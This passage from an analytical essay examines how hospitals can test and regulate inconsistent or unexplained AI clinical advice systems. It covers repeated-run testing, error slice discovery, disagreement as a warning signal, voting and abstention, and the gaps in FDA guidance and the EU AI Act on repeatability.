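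Medical history gives defenders of accurate systems that nobody can explain a strong argument. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, which remove far more tissue than other breast operations, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which doctors hoped would protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

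On this view, a hospital should choose the system that gives the best results. If an unexplained system is wrong about 50 patients in 1,000 and an explainable one is wrong about 80, choosing the explainable one means wrong advice for 30 more people. Comparing the unexplained system with an ideal adviser would also be unfair, since doctors disagree with one another and can't always give the real reasons for their judgements.

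A known pattern can do harm as well. In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, the errors were easy to find because they all fell in one group of 100 patients. If nobody reviews that group, half of its members get wrong advice while everyone else gets good advice. Scattered errors would give each patient the same 5% risk. Over a long illness that requires ten recommendations, a patient in the affected group can expect five wrong ones, compared with an average of 0.5 if the errors are scattered. If the group consists of people who already get poor care, the pattern adds to an existing injustice. Creel and Hellman also hold that any remaining errors should be spread out.

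The history of aspirin and lithium shows that doctors can use a treatment without knowing how it works, but not that they can do without a pattern to its failures. Even if nobody knows why System B fails on kidney patients, doctors can still use it safely for everyone else, just as they can avoid giving a drug to people it is known to harm. Doctors have no usable rule of this kind for System C, whether or not engineers understand its computations.

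Defenders of unpredictable AI systems can answer that doctors already prescribe drugs that fail some patients unpredictably. But doctors can often see whether a drug is working and change it if it isn't. Mrs. Hale's doctor can't change the treatment in this way after surgery. The comparison therefore supports using an unpredictable system more for decisions that doctors can monitor and reverse than for a choice like hers.

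The comparison between 50 and 80 errors also leaves out review by specialists. Suppose the explainable system's 80 errors all fall in a known group of 160 patients, while the unexplained system's 50 errors are scattered across all 1,000 cases. If nobody reviews the advice, the unexplained system is better. With 100 reviews, specialists find 50 of the explainable system's errors and leave 30, but they find only about five of the unexplained system's errors and leave 45. The explainable system leaves fewer errors once the hospital can review at least 67 cases.

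The argument for scattered errors is strongest when a hospital has no capacity for review, or when nobody would act on a pattern. But it assumes that the errors really are scattered, and an undiscovered pattern may still affect one group more than others. For example, Gourabathina and colleagues found extra errors for women after adding stray spaces to messages. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would miss those errors.

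Many defenders accept that hospitals should use an unexplained system only for tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate. For System C, tests can measure only how often it is right across a whole population of patients, so the decision to use it depends on how accurate doctors would be without it. If doctors working alone would choose the wrong treatment for 30% of these patients, following System C's advice would spare about ten patients in every hundred from a mistake. If the doctors would be wrong for only 10%, following it would lead to the wrong treatment for about ten more patients in every hundred.

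## What can be tested and required when the explanation is incomplete?

A hospital can measure how a system behaves without knowing why. By running it enough times on past cases, staff can find out how often its advice changes, what sort of rewording changes it, and sometimes which patients get the wrong advice. They can also treat disagreement between runs as a warning, which in one direct comparison worked better than asking the model to rate its confidence. The main American and European rules require developers to tell doctors something about how a system works, but set no limit on how often its recommendations may conflict.

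### Testing before use

The simplest test is to give the system the same cases repeatedly, in separate sessions. Three runs are too few. If a system recommends chemotherapy for a patient 60% of the time and surgery 40% of the time, three runs will all give the same recommendation 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), so the test will often miss the inconsistency. Five runs will all match 9% of the time, and ten runs less than 1%.

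Repeated runs also help a hospital choose between products. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions. Mehta also simulated evaluations with only one run per question, and 29.3% of them ranked the models in a different order from the full results.

The tester also has to check that the runs can differ. Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical actions in more than 99% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the programming interface didn't fully apply the temperature until Mehta changed another setting. A hospital that missed this might have taken the matching answers as a sign that the cases were easy.

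To test the effect of wording, the hospital needs several phrasings of each case and an equal number of repeats of the original, so it can subtract ordinary variation between runs. It should also count individual changes instead of comparing averages, as the pilot study by Li and colleagues shows. GPT-4.1-mini got 59.9% of 949 diagnosis questions right in their original form. The middle columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and the share of questions on which the model's result changed.

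| Change to the question | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom history removed | 25% | 3% | 38.0% |
| Test results removed | 12% | 3% | 51.3% |
| Urgency and anxiety added | 7% | 6% | 58.7% |
| Rewritten in the first person | 8% | 7% | 59.6% |

Rewriting a question in the first person changed the outcome about as often as removing the patient's test results did. Removing the test results mostly made answers worse, but the first-person version improved and worsened answers about equally often, so it barely affected accuracy. The rates don't appear to exclude changes that would have occurred if the original question had simply been repeated. At a temperature of 0.7, such changes could account for a good part of the last two rows.

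Matched pairs, which are two versions of one case that differ in a single fact, make the same comparison more precise. If only Mrs. Hale's name changes, the advice should stay the same, but if the second version adds severe heart failure, the system should recommend surgery less often. A hospital needs both kinds of pair, because a program that always answers "chemotherapy" would pass every test that changes only an irrelevant fact. Its doctors should also write down the expected result before each test, because afterwards they could easily think of a medical reason for almost any answer.

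With an LLM, the tester should compare how often the system gives a recommendation over many runs, instead of comparing single answers. Suppose the system recommends surgery in 60% of runs without the heart failure and 55% with it. A single run of each version might give surgery without the heart failure and chemotherapy with it, which would look like a pass even though the heart failure had almost no effect.

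### Searching for groups with many errors

These tests start from a fact that someone suspects. Slice discovery instead searches automatically for groups of cases, or slices, in which a system makes unusually many errors. The software needs cases with known right answers, which it sorts by recorded facts or by similarity in the text or images. It then reports the groups with the highest error rates. If System C goes wrong whenever the scan report exceeds a certain length, such a search could find that rule, and doctors could then use System C as safely as System B.

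A search through many groups will also find patterns that don't exist. Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of cases of every kind, and the software examines 1,000 groups of 20 patients. By chance, about 11 of those groups will contain six or more errors, an apparent error rate of at least 30%. The hospital therefore has to test each of these groups again on new patients. If it tests 20 new patients from each, a group with a true error rate of 10% has about a 1% chance of showing six or more errors again. A group with a true error rate of 40% would do so about 87% of the time.

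The search can only use what the hospital records, so it would miss a shortcut like the pneumonia network's if all the X-rays came from one hospital. Rare diseases are also a problem, because a hospital with six bile-duct patients has too few to confirm anything.

Any test result applies only to the version tested, so the hospital should record the model's exact version, settings and standing instructions with each recommendation. It can also keep a fixed set of cases and rerun it after every update. If two runs of the old version conflict on 15% of these cases, but a run of the old version and a run of the new one conflict on 30%, the update has probably changed the advice, and doctors who know the old version's weaknesses need to know. If the provider doesn't disclose updates, rerunning the set every month may be the only way to notice one.

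### Disagreement as a warning

Once a system is in use, the hospital can run each new case several times and look for disagreement. Mehta tested how well this works with agents answering general-knowledge questions. Each question came with ten passages, and the agent had to combine facts from the two relevant ones. It could search the titles, open a passage or give its answer. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions each model took in ten runs.

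| Model | Accuracy with one or two sequences | Accuracy with four or more | Accuracy of a single run | Accuracy when three answers agreed | Questions on which three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

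All four models were much more accurate on questions that they approached in the same way each time. Part of the gap arises because easy questions produce both consistent behaviour and right answers. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained strong for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and disappeared for Claude. Mehta suggests that Claude was consistent and right so often that little variation remained to analyse.

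The warning was least reliable on the 36 hard questions, which Mehta defined as those the models together got right less than 40% of the time. On these, three of the four models were slightly less accurate when they behaved consistently. Counting each model separately, 52 of the 61 consistent results on hard questions were marked wrong. About 30% of those 52 were scoring mistakes, such as rejecting "Kelly Osbourne" because the key had "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With more lenient scoring, consistent results were 9 to 16 points more accurate for every model.

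So the reversal was probably an artefact of the scoring, but about 36 of the 61 consistent results were still wrong. That proportion is not a general error rate, because Mehta chose the hard questions for having many wrong answers. But the results show that a model can repeat a mistake with hardly any variation, as Gemma 2 did on medical exam questions. If all ten runs recommend surgery for Mrs. Hale, her doctor still has to check the recommendation.

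The warning is much more useful to a reviewer for some models than for others. A reviewer who checked only the questions on which Gemini took more than four different sequences would have found 54% of its errors, and 72% of the reviews would have turned up an error. With Claude, the best available warning would have led the reviewer to 64% of the errors, but only 24% of the reviews would have turned up an error, compared with about 17% for questions picked at random. None of the questions was medical, and the figures are probably a little optimistic because Mehta picked the best measure for each model using the same questions.

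Lowering the temperature can remove the inconsistency that warns users the advice may be unreliable, without improving the advice. In a small test with 20 questions, Claude averaged 1.7 different sequences per question at a temperature of 0.7 and 1.0 at a temperature of 0, but its accuracy was 85% at both.

### Stated confidence and abstention

Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation than running it several times, but Mehta found it much less useful. After each run, three of the models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Mehta then calculated how often a question the model got wrong was more doubtful, by each measure, than one it got right, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement between five runs scored 0.65 for Claude, 0.73 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. Stated confidence scored 0.52, 0.55 and 0.48 respectively, and combining the two did not help. This fits the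 Princeton team's finding that models are poor at identifying their own failures.

A hospital can also have the system abstain, giving no recommendation and passing the case to a specialist, whenever three runs disagree. In Mehta's data, this raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the models, which then answered 54–62% of the questions. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 73.4%, though it left more than a third of the questions unanswered. Differences between runs in Gemini's choice of actions had been a good warning of errors, but differences in its final answers were not, and a doctor usually sees only the final answer.

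The published figures also suggest a flaw in how the answers were compared. On the questions where Claude's three answers did not all agree, its single runs must have been right about 71% of the time for its overall accuracy to be 81.5%. But when three answers really conflict and only one answer is correct, at most two of them (67%) can be right. Some of the disagreements must therefore have been different wordings of the same answer.

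A hospital would have the same difficulty with "chemotherapy first" and "neoadjuvant treatment", which mean the same thing in Mrs. Hale's case. Software that compares the answers can also be too strict. Li and colleagues had clinicians check pairs of diagnoses that LLM judges had classed as different, and the clinicians often considered them close. If the hospital sorts answers by treatment before comparing them, specialists will see fewer false alarms.

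When a system abstains, a specialist has to take the case. Mehta warns that a system may abstain more often on rare kinds of question or in minority languages, so that some groups get less use out of it. Automatic referral to a specialist might help a patient with a rare tumour, unless it means waiting another month. A hospital should therefore count abstentions as well as errors for each patient group.

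### What voting can and cannot fix

Instead of abstaining, the system could return whichever answer is most common. With two treatments and five independent runs, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five right answers. For p = 0.80, they add up to about 0.94, the figure already given for System A. For p = 0.40, they are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, so accuracy falls to about 0.32. Voting favours the system's most frequent answer, so if bias is judged by that answer, voting reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged.

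Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly on half of a hospital's questions and a 40% chance on the other half. A single run is right 60% of the time and a vote of five about 63%, because voting lowers accuracy on the harder questions, which cancels most of the gain on the easier ones. With more than two options, voting can help even when the model is right less than half the time. If the right treatment gets 40% of the answers and three wrong ones get 20% each, the right one will usually win.

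Mehta found gains of only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points from voting across three runs. With ten runs, Llama gained 4.4 points while Gemini lost 0.4. Mehta contrasts these results with gains of 5 to 17 points in earlier tests, where models reasoned through a question without tools. Mehta thinks voting helps agents less because an early wrong action commits a run to the wrong path, and several runs may start with the same wrong action.

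Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini answer each of a set of difficult science questions 320 times, giving a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. Statistical theory predicts this for independent runs, so the result mainly confirms that the runs were close to independent. Averaging eight runs of System A, which has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16 on each question, would cut the variance to 0.02 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.06, but averaging would not change System C's error.

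### The American condition of independent review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it helps to diagnose or treat patients, unless it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. This guidance is not legally binding. It was issued on 29 January and replaced a version from 6 January.

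Software stays outside device regulation only if it works with ordinary medical information, such as a radiologist's written report, and does not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A program that reads Mrs. Hale's scan is therefore a device, and so is one intended to advise her daughter instead of her doctor.

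To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that they identify patient groups with "untested or highly variable algorithm performance" and that the software report missing or unexpected patient information. A developer who knows that a system fails on kidney patients would therefore have reason to tell doctors.

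The agency doesn't consider the review condition met if a decision is urgent, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the wording that made urgent uses automatically fail the condition about supporting a decision, and added urgent decisions to the discussion of independent review.

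One part of the guidance could reduce the harm from inconsistent advice. Software that recommends only one treatment normally fails the condition about supporting a decision, although FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. Mrs. Hale has two defensible options, so a developer who wants to avoid device regulation should list both. The order of the list might still change from run to run, but her doctor would see that she has a choice.

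None of the four conditions concerns whether the software would give the same recommendation again. An LLM could recommend surgery on Monday and chemotherapy on Tuesday, citing a sound guideline each time, and her doctor could independently review both recommendations. The doctor would be checking whether each recommendation is justified, not whether the model based it on the cited guideline.

### The European rules and their new dates

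The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment before sale. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The system's instructions must cover its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it.

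Article 15 comes closest to requiring repeatability. A system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifetime. But System A could be right about 80% of patients every month for years, which is consistent in one sense, and still give Mrs. Hale different advice on each run.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which in healthcare include emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public services, but not treatment advice in general. Mr. Reed might have this right if a public body used AI to refuse him access to care, but Mrs. Hale probably would not have it for a surgery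 recommendation.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed most of these requirements. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Articles 13, 14 and 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by product laws such as the one on medical devices. The Omnibus didn't change Article 86, which had a starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rule classifying Annex III uses as high-risk won't apply until December 2027, so the right that Article 86 grants may have little practical effect before then.

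Two other provisions could weaken the requirements for hospitals. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament and Council allowed the European Commission to limit particular requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

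| Rule | Repeatability | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on independent review | Not addressed | Basis of each recommendation, data and study results |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Only through reported accuracy and robustness | Information for interpreting the output |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Not addressed | Ability to understand limits and override |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent performance, but no test of repeated answers | Not addressed |
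| AI Act, Article 86 | Not addressed | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision |

None of these rules requires a developer to run the same patient's case twice, sets a maximum rate of conflicting answers, or requires proof that an explanation accurately reflects what produced the output. Whether the American and European rules apply also depends on what the developer intends the software for, so they may not cover a general chatbot that a doctor consults about Mrs. Hale. A hospital can fill part of the gap with purchasing contracts that require repeat-run results, access to fixed versions and notice of updates.

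### Reviewed advice and systems that act alone

Repeated runs suit advice that a clinician reviews. If ten runs split six to four, the software can show Mrs. Hale's doctor both treatments and the split to weigh. Showing only one answer chosen by vote would hide the most useful information. Three runs of Mehta's agents cost between $0.03 and $0.15 per question, far less than ten minutes of a specialist's time. The main danger is that the doctor will check less carefully when all the runs agree, so it may help to have the doctor record a choice before seeing the system's.

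For a system that acts alone, a warning is useful only if it stops the action. If GPT-5's results held across 1,000 cases, a system that acted on every answer would make about 204 mistakes. One that acted only when three runs agreed would pass 448 cases to people and make about 66 mistakes in the other 552, which nobody would check. That many unchecked mistakes might be acceptable for appointment reminders, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but not for starting chemotherapy.

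Voting and averaging also have to happen before the system acts. Hägele and colleagues note that combining attempts is impractical for systems that act in the world, because these systems usually can't return to the starting point and try again. An agent choosing among five plans for a prescription, for example, has to compare them before it sends one to the pharmacy.

Testing therefore matters more for a system that acts alone, because no doctor will catch what the tests miss. The hospital should use such a system only for patient groups on which it has tested the system separately, and suspend it after an update until it has rerun the fixed set of cases. Software that reproduces an answer exactly is also worth its extra cost for these systems, because investigators can rerun the case that led to a harmful action, changing one fact at a time. Exact repetition is less valuable when a doctor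 reviews the advice, and it can hide that the system nearly gave a different answer.
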